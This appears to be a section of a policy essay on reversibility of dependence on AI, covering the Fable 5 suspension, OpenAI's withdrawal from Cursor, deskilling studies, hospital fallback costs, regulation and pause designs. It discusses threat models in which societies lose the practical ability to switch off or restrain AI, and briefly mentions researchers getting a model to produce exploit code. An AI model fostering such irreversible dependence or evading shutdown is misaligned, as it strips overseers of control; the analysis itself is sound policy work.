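Service outages could in principle give researchers many small versions of the Italian ban. They come without warning and hit every user at once, so a sudden drop in output is probably due to the outage. But someone who loses a chatbot for three hours can answer email and return to the hard task later. A study of only those three hours would overstate the loss, because some of the work was just delayed. Researchers also can't learn N from an outage, since everyone affected is already a user, and most can open a rival's chatbot in another tab.

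The suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted much longer. According to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*, Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. Researchers had reportedly found a way to make it produce code for exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the US government ordered the company to deny access to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not quickly check the nationality of millions of users, so it switched off Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5, for everybody. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Schenck (2026) confirms that the return was worldwide in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*.

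Three days was too short for anyone to become very dependent on Fable 5. No office had reorganised itself around the model, and no one's skills had faded because of it. Users could go back to what they had been using on 8 June, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, or try a competitor. For less than three weeks, they lost the improvement that Fable 5 offered over those models. In that respect, the episode was more like a very short halt in AI development than a loss of AI.

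The model came back with new restrictions. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Anthropic had added a filter that blocks sensitive requests and sometimes catches harmless coding tasks too. Until 7 July, subscribers could also spend only half of their weekly allowance on the model. A group called BridgeMind reran its coding tests and said that the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter kept passing tasks to Opus 4.8. No one has independently verified those numbers, but if they are roughly right, some users had not fully recovered when the service returned. The reports include many complaints but no measurements of how much work people got done, so we can't tell from them how large the loss was.

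### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a popular code editor in which programmers can choose among AI models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Unlike users of Fable 5, who had almost no notice, Cursor's users had 76 days to prepare, which OpenAI described as the most notice its contract allowed.

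IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. He had an interest in playing down the loss, but the figure gives some idea of its scale. If the users behind that 5% did a tenth less work after changing models, Cursor's users as a whole would lose about half a percent of their output. Many could keep using OpenAI's models by buying access from OpenAI directly, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, and connecting it to Cursor themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for people using its Claude models in Cursor.

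Since Cursor's users would never have to work without AI, OpenAI's plan can't show whether they depend on it.

### Why losing one product differs from losing them all

People could switch to another capable model in Italy, in the Fable 5 suspension and in OpenAI's plan for Cursor. Their losses show roughly how much better their preferred product was than the next best one. Italy's 6.4% is therefore not an estimate of what programmers would lose if every advanced model disappeared.

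Losing all AI services at once would also be harder to handle than losing one. A single firm that loses its AI supplier can switch to a rival, hire a contractor or ask a partner for help. If every firm lost AI in the same week, there would be no rival to switch to, and firms would all be looking for the same experienced people, who might be too few to meet the demand.

A short withdrawal of AI may either exaggerate or understate the lasting damage. It may exaggerate it because people have not yet adapted, as seems to have happened in the first two days of the Italian ban. It may understate it because people can put off difficult work for three weeks but not for a year, and a firm that expects its AI back soon has no reason to retrain anyone. The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. Every professional programmer in Italy in 2023 had learned to code before ChatGPT existed. That is no longer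 true of the youngest programmers, and Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that they are the ones to worry about.

A better test would be a longer version of Liu and colleagues' fifteen-minute experiment. An employer would randomly assign some teams to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then take AI away from everyone for several weeks and measure how much the two groups differed and how long the difference lasted. The Polish hospitals had part of this design, with AI available on some days and not others, but they had no group of doctors who had never used the system.

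## Why dependence on more capable AI may be harder to reverse

The losses that researchers have measured so far, such as those from Italy's ChatGPT ban, are mostly modest. But the people they studied were using AI for jobs that they could still do themselves. The case for worrying more about future systems has four premises:

1. Competition rewards firms and governments for handing more consequential work to more capable AI.
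2. People who hand work over gradually lose the ability to do it and to check it.
3. Stopping therefore costs more and more.
4. If the cost of stopping rises faster than the evidence of danger, societies will keep running systems that they would otherwise have stopped.

"Otherwise" here means "if they had kept the ability to go back". The team in the earlier example produces 130 a week with AI (A), would have produced 100 had it never adopted AI (N), and produces 80 just after losing it (R). Suppose the AI has some chance each week of causing an accident whose harm equals 1,000 units of output. A team that had kept its old abilities would lose 30 a week by switching off, so it should switch off once the chance of an accident exceeds 3%. The dependent team would lose 50, so it should switch off only once the chance exceeds 5%. In general, if the accident would do harm H, dependence raises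 the threshold from (A − N)/H to (A − R)/H.

If the best estimate of the risk is 4%, the dependent team keeps running a system that it would stop if it weren't dependent. That choice is reasonable, because the team expects to lose 40 a week by continuing and 50 by stopping. If the team made a mistake, it was in letting its old abilities lapse earlier.

### Losing influence little by little

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of where this could lead. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. More importantly, none of them can run without people. Wages make up about 60% of US national income and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses have to employ people and sell them things they want. A government that needs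 taxpayers, clerks and soldiers can't safely antagonise all of them, and soldiers can refuse an order.

AI could remove this second protection by doing the work people do now. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. People as a whole could lose their say even if no AI sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked. In the milder version, people grow richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

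Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from replacing workers could also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. The researchers acknowledge that nobody, themselves included, has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing all this.

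Their conclusion, an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, goes well beyond the four premises, which concern only whether a society would stop a particular system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not disempower people permanently, because people may still have effective rights to decide, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

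### The pressure to hand work over

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. A human expert takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few such obligations when they use AI. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

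The best-known case against this is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades and left people in charge. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also examined about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are hard to test for safety. If reliance on AI grows this slowly, people have time to notice and correct mistakes.

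The figure for working hours is more than two years old, but the finding about high-stakes uses is harder to dismiss, because those are the uses where dependence would be most dangerous. Slow adoption has a drawback, though, when it comes from having to reorganise work around a technology, because that reorganisation also makes the technology harder to abandon quickly. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably because owners had to redesign their factories around it. A redesigned factory could not have gone back to steam in a week. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

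Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition favours recklessness. They describe Waymo as cautious and the most successful developer of self-driving cars. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. In older industries such as meatpacking and aviation, companies did compete by cutting corners on safety until regulators made them bear the cost.

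This is good evidence that careless delegation can be bad for business. But competition could still reward delegation to AI that works well. Waymo's success, for example, means AI does more of the driving. Customers and regulators can also see a crash, whereas a firm that lets its staff's skills fade has lower costs and doesn't have to answer for the loss until its system fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis excludes military AI, where the pressure to delegate may be strongest.

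### Losing the ability to do the work and to check it

The evidence that people lose skills to AI is mixed (the colonoscopy studies conflict, for example) and somewhat stronger for beginners than for experts. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the loss could begin before AI takes over any work. A medical student who expects AI to read scans in ten years may choose another speciality. If enough students do the same, hospitals will run short of radiologists and need the AI even if it turns out worse than expected.

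However, better systems make fewer errors, so losing the ability to check them may matter less. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answers, for example. If an AI made one mistake for every ten that doctors made, more patients would die if doctors had to do the work to stay in practice.

Rarer errors are harder to detect. If errors occur at random at a rate *p*, a reviewer has to check about 3/*p* answers to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one. That means 300 answers at an error rate of 1 in 100, and 30,000 at 1 in 10,000. Checking 30,000 answers at 50 per working day would take more than two years. A reviewer who almost never finds an error also has little reason to stay alert. Language models' errors are also hard to notice because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the models state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as facts.

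A system that makes fewer errors harms fewer people, other things being equal, but people may respond to its reliability by trusting it with more. If the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, but users hand over decisions in which a mistake does twenty times as much harm, the expected harm doubles. People couldn't hand such decisions to calculators, which only do arithmetic.

Governments could instead require human control by law. The simplest law would require a person to approve every decision, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect this to fail in most settings. Either the person approves decisions without properly checking them, or a competitor without the approval step wins. A law that binds every competitor deals with the second problem but not the first, because a doctor who is required to sign every report may still be unable to spot the errors.

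Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in less constant forms of control, such as audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, automatic cut-offs, limits on what a system can access, and designs that let people undo what it does. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers now supervise machines. This weakens the second premise considerably, because people can often check work they couldn't do themselves. An auditor who can't read a scan can still compare a system's readings with later biopsies. But if the audit finds that the system is failing, somebody has to do its work after it is switched off.

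### A hospital network that can't switch off

Ibrahim and colleagues expect medical departments to reorganise around AI over time and reduce human oversight. A hypothetical hospital network takes 2,000 scans a day and employs 40 radiologists, who read 50 each. It adopts an AI system that reads every scan, and over eight years it lets the number of radiologists fall to 12. Auditors then find that the system misses a kind of tumour in one scan in a thousand, or two patients a day.

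The medical director has the legal power to switch the system off, and the health ministry can order her to. But her 12 radiologists can read only 600 scans a day, so 1,400 a day would go unread and the backlog would reach 39,200 in four weeks. If one in a hundred of those scans shows something urgent, 14 patients a day would be diagnosed late. She leaves the system on because missing two tumours a day is better than delaying 14 urgent diagnoses. With 40 radiologists, she could have switched it off that afternoon, assuming they would catch the tumours and make no extra mistakes.

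If the system fails mainly in one group of patients, such as people with a certain implant, she could still have the 12 radiologists recheck those scans. She could also buy a rival system, and a network that had already tested one could switch quickly. Competition between suppliers is therefore a strong objection to the third premise when the fault lies in a single product. Switching helps much less if both suppliers built on the same underlying model, or if the ministry now distrusts all such systems.

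The loss from stopping also grows partly because AI becomes more valuable. If a better model lifts the team in the earlier example from 130 to 180, the loss from switching it off doubles from 50 to 100, although the team's dependence is still 20. That increase is no cause for regret, unlike the hospital's loss of 28 radiologists whom the network could have kept or replaced.

By Sienicki and Sienicki's criteria, the hospital still has the right to decide, but it has no quick replacement for the AI. Its position is bad but not permanent, because its management could start training radiologists again, although recovery would take years.

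### Whether warnings come in time

The fourth premise depends on how people react to danger, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts like Kulveit's get this badly wrong. He objects that they include only feedback that makes the risks worse, and leave out the conflict, organised resistance and changes of public mood that have often redirected earlier technologies. He also stresses that people act on what they believe about a situation, as in a bank run, where fear alone can bring down a sound bank. The public might likewise turn against an AI system long before anyone had proved it dangerous.

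Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That could happen, but workers and voters would have plenty of influence in the early stages, and Jedlička is right that they would probably use it. However, people who resist would not necessarily want AI switched off. Jedlička includes attachment and lock-in among the forces that gradual accounts neglect, and people who are attached to a system may fight to keep it.

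The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's pause in training show that governments and companies can act fast. But Fable 5's users could go back to older models, so suspending it caused little disruption. Neither case shows what a government would do about a system that hospitals and banks had relied on for eight years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI's economic effects would be slow, but argued that its use in cyberattacks and biological attacks could justify extraordinary restrictions on AI companies. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who can do harm without reorganising anything.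 But they argued that restrictions would delay these threats by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather pay for better defences in hospitals, power grids and schools.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted that governments have so far done little of this. In the United States, they blame layers of procedure and too many bodies that can block a decision. Resilience to dependence would take similar sustained spending, on staff and backup systems that look wasteful as long as the AI works. In a follow-up guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they said they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes. Dependence is one of these diffuse risks. Their account therefore gives good reasons to think that societies could keep their reliance on AI reversible, but less reason to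 expect that they will.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and has co-written a proposed international agreement to stop the training of more powerful models, so he is not neutral. He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose this ability. Most are technical or diplomatic, such as chips spreading too widely to track, but one is "societal dependence and public support".

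Barnett argues that the most visible downsides of restraining AI grow as it becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life. He thinks the dangers of continuing would probably outweigh these downsides, but voters see the downsides first. Investors are also paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. The public may come to love AI companions or credit AI with medical breakthroughs, and companies can promise such breakthroughs before they exist. Job losses and criminal misuse could instead turn the public against AI.

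Barnett rates each of the 15 developments as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. He rates societal dependence as difficult to reverse without giving a separate reason, but his other ratings suggest one. He considers the political influence of AI companies reversible, perhaps because a new government could curb it, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because nobody could find and delete every copy. Dependence lies between the two. A society could retrain its radiologists and rebuild its old systems, but that would take years and a lot of money, and no single law could do it. Barnett also thinks that dependence and company influence make each other worse. Politicians find it hard to oppose a company whose product everyone needs, and the company can use its influence to increase dependence on that product.

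Barnett sees no clear point of no return for any of these developments, so he urges governments to act early. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that reasoning. They argue that restrictions based on harms that haven't happened yet need a stronger justification, and that governments that adopt them tend to keep asking for more power. But for now Barnett only wants governments to track chips, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to China. These measures would not by themselves stop anyone from building anything, and would do little to reduce society's dependence on AI.

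The restraint that Barnett wants to keep possible would ban the training of more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones, partly because allowing continued use would make the ban cheaper and more popular. The hospital network could keep its AI system, while those who had counted on better models, such as investors in data centres, would lose out. But Barnett says that if governments couldn't trust their methods for telling training from ordinary use, they might, as a last resort, have to power down the chips altogether. The hospital network would then lose its AI system and have 12 radiologists for 2,000 scans a day.

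## Ways to reduce reliance without slowing development

Users can reduce their dependence on AI, and their risk of losing it, without developers slowing down. The hospital network made its mistake when it let its radiologists go, years before anyone thought of switching the AI off. Practice, retained experts and tested fallbacks reduce dependence because they maintain what a user can produce just after losing AI (R), or shorten the recovery. A second supplier or a locally held model doesn't change R, but makes the user less likely to lose AI at all.

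### Practising without AI

Airlines faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert to airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. Autopilots had made flying safer and more precise, but pilots who used them all the time got no practice and might be slower to recover an aircraft when something went wrong. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low. Its European counterpart, EASA (2013), recommended much the same.

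The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and let the captain judge when conditions allow it. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. These recommendations are voluntary, as is the guidance for airlines in the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022). However, US rules require airlines to train pilots in specific manual skills, including slow flight, stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

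The case for practice rests mostly on evidence that skills fade, not on trials of how much practice is enough. The FAA cites a NASA study that found that mental skills, such as navigating and recognising a failure, erode quickly without use. Eleven years after the first alert, ICAO's regional safety advisory *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) cited an industry survey in which a significant number of pilots had lost some manual skill and come to rely too much on automation. So advice has not solved the problem, although pilots might have lost more skill without it.

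An office could copy the airlines by having staff do some real work without AI every week, including diagnosing faults. If the team in the earlier example spends a tenth of its time working without AI, at a rate of 100 a week instead of 130, its weekly output falls from 130 to 127. That is a small loss if the practice keeps R at 100 instead of 80. Nobody knows whether a tenth of the time would be enough, and most offices have no equivalent of the simulator checks an airline could use to find out.

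### Tools that leave people some of the work

Beginners have no skills to maintain yet, so they need tools that let them learn. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in mathematics classes. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and others with a tutor version with instructions to protect learning. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than students without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group did 17% worse than students who had never had it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the tutor group did about as well as those students. The tutor version prevented the harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

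Tools that withhold answers can discourage weaker learners and make them rely on the system more, according to research cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026). Users can also switch to a chatbot that answers everything. Maier and colleagues therefore left the AI unrestricted and tried to change how people used it. They had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only on request. One group saw feedback between problems on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. Another earned 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. A third group got both the feedback and the points, a fourth got neither, and a control group had no AI.

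The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised the odds of a correct answer by about half in a final test without AI (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Both results are fragile because the researchers used one-sided tests, and both would narrowly miss significance in the usual two-sided tests. The points made people use the assistant less but did not improve their test scores.

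The plain assistant did little harm in this experiment. People who had used it without feedback or points got 62% of the test right, against 65% for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues had found clearer losses with similar problems. Maier and colleagues suggest that the results differed because people in their experiment had to ask for a full answer. Fewer than 40% of people with the plain assistant ever did so, whereas most of the AI group in one of Liu's experiments had used AI mainly to get answers. If this explanation is right, developers could prevent much of the harm with little effort by offering a hint first.

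Penalizing requests for help has weaker support. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, some people lost 0.1 points each time they asked for help and others lost 0.18. Those with the smaller penalty asked twice as often. Once the AI was gone, they had improved by 1.32 correctly placed items a minute, compared with 1.66 for those with the larger penalty and 1.95 for people who never had AI. With only 124 participants, these differences were barely distinguishable from chance, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. After the researchers accounted for this, how often people asked made no difference.

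Prompts that make people question finished work have done no better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with errors planted in three of them. Before giving a final verdict, some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and some just clicked to proceed. No prompt led people to accept faulty drafts significantly less often than just clicking did. The assumptions prompt looked best in the raw figures, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, it was associated with less accurate checking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which such prompts made people defer to machines more.

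The more successful tools had people do part of the task themselves, while these prompts asked them to comment on work the AI had already done. But the trials followed learners for short periods, so they can't show whether a better-designed tool would preserve an expert's skill for years. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models to express uncertainty more accurately. That should reduce overreliance, but a user who knows an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one.

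### Fallbacks and retained experts

A fallback is a tested way to carry on a function without the AI system that normally performs it. It doesn't have to work as well as the AI. A bank could return to simple fixed rules for spotting fraud and accept more false alarms, or an office could handle urgent cases and let the others wait. A written plan can go out of date without anyone noticing, so a firm can check it by switching the AI off for a day and measuring what happens. This also gives the firm an estimate of R that it otherwise wouldn't have.

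Firms also need to keep people who know how to do the work. These experts are more useful as a backup than as a check on the AI while it is running. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with crowd workers on teaching decisions. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasons instead of a label, the two groups did not differ significantly. Experts kept as a backup should therefore do some of the work before they see the AI's answer.

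### A second supplier, or a model of one's own

A firm that wants to be able to switch AI suppliers has to keep its instructions, data and test cases in a form that works with any model, and regularly try a rival's model on them. This means paying for the tests and giving up features that only one supplier offers, but the firm can then switch within days if its supplier raises prices, retires a model or cuts it off. OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor would have been much more disruptive if Cursor had offered only OpenAI's models.

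Two suppliers can still fail together. Suppose each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures were unrelated, both would be down at once for less than one hour a year. But if both ran on the same cloud, and it caused half of each one's downtime, they would be down together for about 44 hours a year. Adding the second supplier would then only halve a firm's downtime, instead of cutting it a hundredfold. This could easily happen, because Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds each sell models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

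A shared source of chips causes a slower problem. If deliveries stopped, chips already in data centres would keep working, but a supplier might lack the capacity to take on a failed rival's customers. Two models can also share a flaw because their developers trained them on the same data or built them on the same open-weight model. A government order covering all frontier models would remove both suppliers at once.

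An open-weight model on the firm's own machines avoids most of these shared failures, but it requires hardware and staff, and the model is weaker. The size of the gap is uncertain. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that open-weight models are around eight months behind the best closed ones, twice Epoch AI's recent figure. Either lag would be tolerable in a fallback. If the example team could produce 115 a week with an older model, losing its main supplier would reduce its output by 15 a week instead of 50. If the local model turned out to be unsafe, though, the team would be back at 80.

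### What a plan might cost one hospital network

The hospital network can combine most of these measures. The following figures are invented. Suppose 1,200 of its 2,000 daily scans need reading within a week and the other 800 can wait eight weeks. If the AI stops, the 12 radiologists can read 600 scans a day, so the queue of more urgent scans grows by 600 a day. After seven days, a new scan in that queue waits a week. The tolerable downtime is therefore seven days, which is probably too short to bring in another system safely.

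To last eight weeks without AI, the network needs 24 doctors who can each read 50 scans a day. So when it adopts AI, it moves 12 of its radiologists into other jobs it needs to fill anyway, such as performing image-guided procedures. To stay in practice, each of the 24 radiologists reads scans without AI for four hours a week, 46 weeks a year, which comes to 4,416 hours a year at $200 an hour. The network also switches the AI off for two days a year to test the plan, and pays a rival supplier to keep ready a backup system that the network has already tried on its own scans.

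| Measure | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Practice without AI (4,416 hours) | $883,200 |
| Two test days | $200,000 |
| Standby contract and trials | $300,000 |
| Total | $1,383,200 |

If a radiologist costs $400,000 a year, the network saves $11.2 million a year by having 28 fewer of them reading scans. The plan costs about an eighth of that, provided the other posts are useful. If the network had to pay the 12 extra doctors just to be available, the plan would cost about $5.7 million, or half the saving.

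The practice sessions also help to check the AI. In four hours each, 24 doctors read 600 scans a week between them. If the AI misses a tumour in one scan in a thousand, as in the earlier example, they have a 95% chance of coming across one within five weeks. (This assumes that they spot the tumour themselves and then compare their reading with the AI's.)

The medical director could then switch the AI off. The 24 doctors would read the 1,200 more urgent scans each day, and the other 800 would wait. The fault causes two missed tumours a day. If a late diagnosis is as bad as a missed tumour, switching the AI off is better as long as fewer than one in 400 of the waiting scans shows something urgent. Patients would also wait longer for the procedures that the 12 doctors normally perform, and after eight weeks the replacement system would have 44,800 scans to clear.

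### What companies disclose

It is hard to tell how many organisations have such plans. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies, and a random 100 of the next 900, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Only 6% of the largest 100 acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use, while 41% acknowledged discrimination. An estimated 1.5% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged overreliance (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 5.5%). Even among top-100 companies in the sectors that experts consider extremely vulnerable to this risk, only 13% acknowledged it.

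Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported doing something to reduce AI risks, but they rarely explained which risk each measure was meant to address. The study covers only what companies publish, so it would miss a bank's fallback if the bank never mentioned it. But the category is much broader than dependence, so even the 6% may not have been thinking about losing AI. Meanwhile, reliance is growing. Saeri and colleagues cite census figures showing that among US companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August.

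### Rules for critical functions

Finance has some of the strictest rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to test their continuity plans every year and to have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical function. Before signing a contract for such a service, they must also consider whether they are becoming too reliant on one supplier. Saeri and colleagues note that DORA requires firms to report major IT incidents but was not designed specifically for AI. It still covers AI that a bank buys as a service.

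DORA also lets EU authorities supervise suppliers directly if so many financial firms use them that a failure could spread. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can demand information and fine suppliers that refuse to provide it. They can only recommend ways to reduce risk, although national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using a supplier. The law is therefore stricter with banks than with their suppliers. A bank's exit plan can also be to move to another AI supplier, so a bank could comply fully without employing anyone who can assess a loan by hand.

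The Financial Stability Board, a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, warned in 2024 that financial firms could come to rely on the same few suppliers of AI models, cloud services and chips. In October 2025 it called for closer monitoring and better data on this reliance, though it can only advise.

Other laws limit what organisations may delegate. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but the EU has deferred those rules to December 2027 or later. Both laws keep a person involved, but neither requires organisations to show that people could do the work if the AI stopped. A regulator could require that instead. For example, a hospital could give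 AI any number of scans, provided it showed every year that its staff could read the urgent ones without it. Under that rule, the hospital network could have cut its scan readers to 24, but not to 12.

### Domestic AI capacity

Governments can reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers by funding AI at home. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on a public supercomputer. A country might want its own model because access to a foreign one can be cut off, as happened when Claude Fable 5 was suspended after the US government ordered Anthropic to deny it to foreign nationals. A ministry that ran its own copy of a model would have been unaffected. But it would still depend on AI as much as before if it had dismissed the clerks who used to do the work.

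Full independence is much harder, because so few countries can make advanced chips. Apertus's developers used Nvidia chips. Fist and colleagues report that, according to the White House, even the best current Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was trained on Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand. A country that already has a data centre could keep running its models if chip exports stopped, but it couldn't easily add or replace machines. For most countries, a stock of open-weight models and enough chips for hospitals, payments and other essential services is a more realistic aim than a rival to the frontier companies.

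Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Fist and colleagues recommend investing in resilience. Their proposals, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, mostly concern cyberattacks and engineered diseases. These measures could save many lives, but they would not help a hospital whose AI system had been withdrawn.

### The price of being prepared

A competitor that skips all this has lower costs. If the hospital network needs its plan only once in 20 years, it will have spent almost $28 million by then, while a rival without a plan has put that money into lower prices or more scanners. The plan may still be worth the money for society, but much of the harm from a failure falls on patients, and the managers who saved the money may have left by then. Saeri and colleagues add that outsiders can't distinguish a company that manages its AI risks quietly from one that ignores them. Patients and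 investors therefore can't reward the careful company. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure, which companies are unlikely to resist for long out of goodwill.

The objection is weaker against the cheaper measures. Practice also helps staff catch the AI's errors, and a firm that can switch supplier can negotiate a better price. But few firms would pay for idle doctors voluntarily, so expensive reserves need a rule that binds every competitor. All US airlines have to train their pilots in manual flying, so none can undercut the others by skipping it. Requiring companies to disclose their dependence on AI might also help. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European ones after the United Kingdom required them to report emissions. Dependence is harder to measure than emissions, though, and a company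 could publish an impressive plan that it has never tested.

National rules work best where competition is mostly local. A hospital can't easily lose its patients to a country with laxer rules, and a retail bank has to follow the rules of any country where it takes deposits. Losing AI would also do the most damage in these sectors. A software company that sells worldwide can argue more credibly that it can't afford a reserve, and armed forces have no common regulator.

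## Ways to slow or halt development while existing services continue

Fallbacks and retained experts take years to build up, while developers replace their models every few months. A slower pace would give hospitals and regulators more time to prepare before people came to rely on the next model. People could keep using the AI they already have, although many imagine a slowdown as somebody unplugging ChatGPT, as Rodriguez notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected a pause in training to have little effect on AI companies' growth.

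Whether customers would notice anything depends on what exactly a government or company restricts.

### What a rule could restrict

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training from restrictions on inference. Governments might want to restrict inference to prevent misuse or the uncontrolled automation of AI research. Other proposals would limit research, the use of AI in research, the release of finished models, or the supply of chips.

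| What the rule limits | What a user of today's services would notice |
|---|---|
| Training runs | No stronger models, but existing ones keep running |
| Research into better methods | Little at first, then perhaps slower falls in price |
| Use of AI in AI research | Possibly slower improvement |
| Release of finished models | New models arrive months later |
| Production of chips | Little at first, then shortages if demand keeps growing |
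| Inference | Loss of the service, or limits on who may use it and for what |

Limits on AI chips need not affect ordinary computers. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments could find and monitor all the large AI facilities with minimal impact on consumer hardware. But the chips used to train models also run them for customers. The computing capacity used to run AI agents has been growing fast, so a freeze on chip production would soon leave users competing for a fixed supply.

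Delaying releases would not slow the rise in capability. As ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains, companies would keep building models but hold each one back longer for testing. Their own staff could be using a much better model than anyone outside.

A restriction on inference would affect users immediately. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was one such restriction. The government's order, which was a private letter from the US Commerce Department according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, concerned who could use the model. Customers lost access even though nobody had stopped any training.

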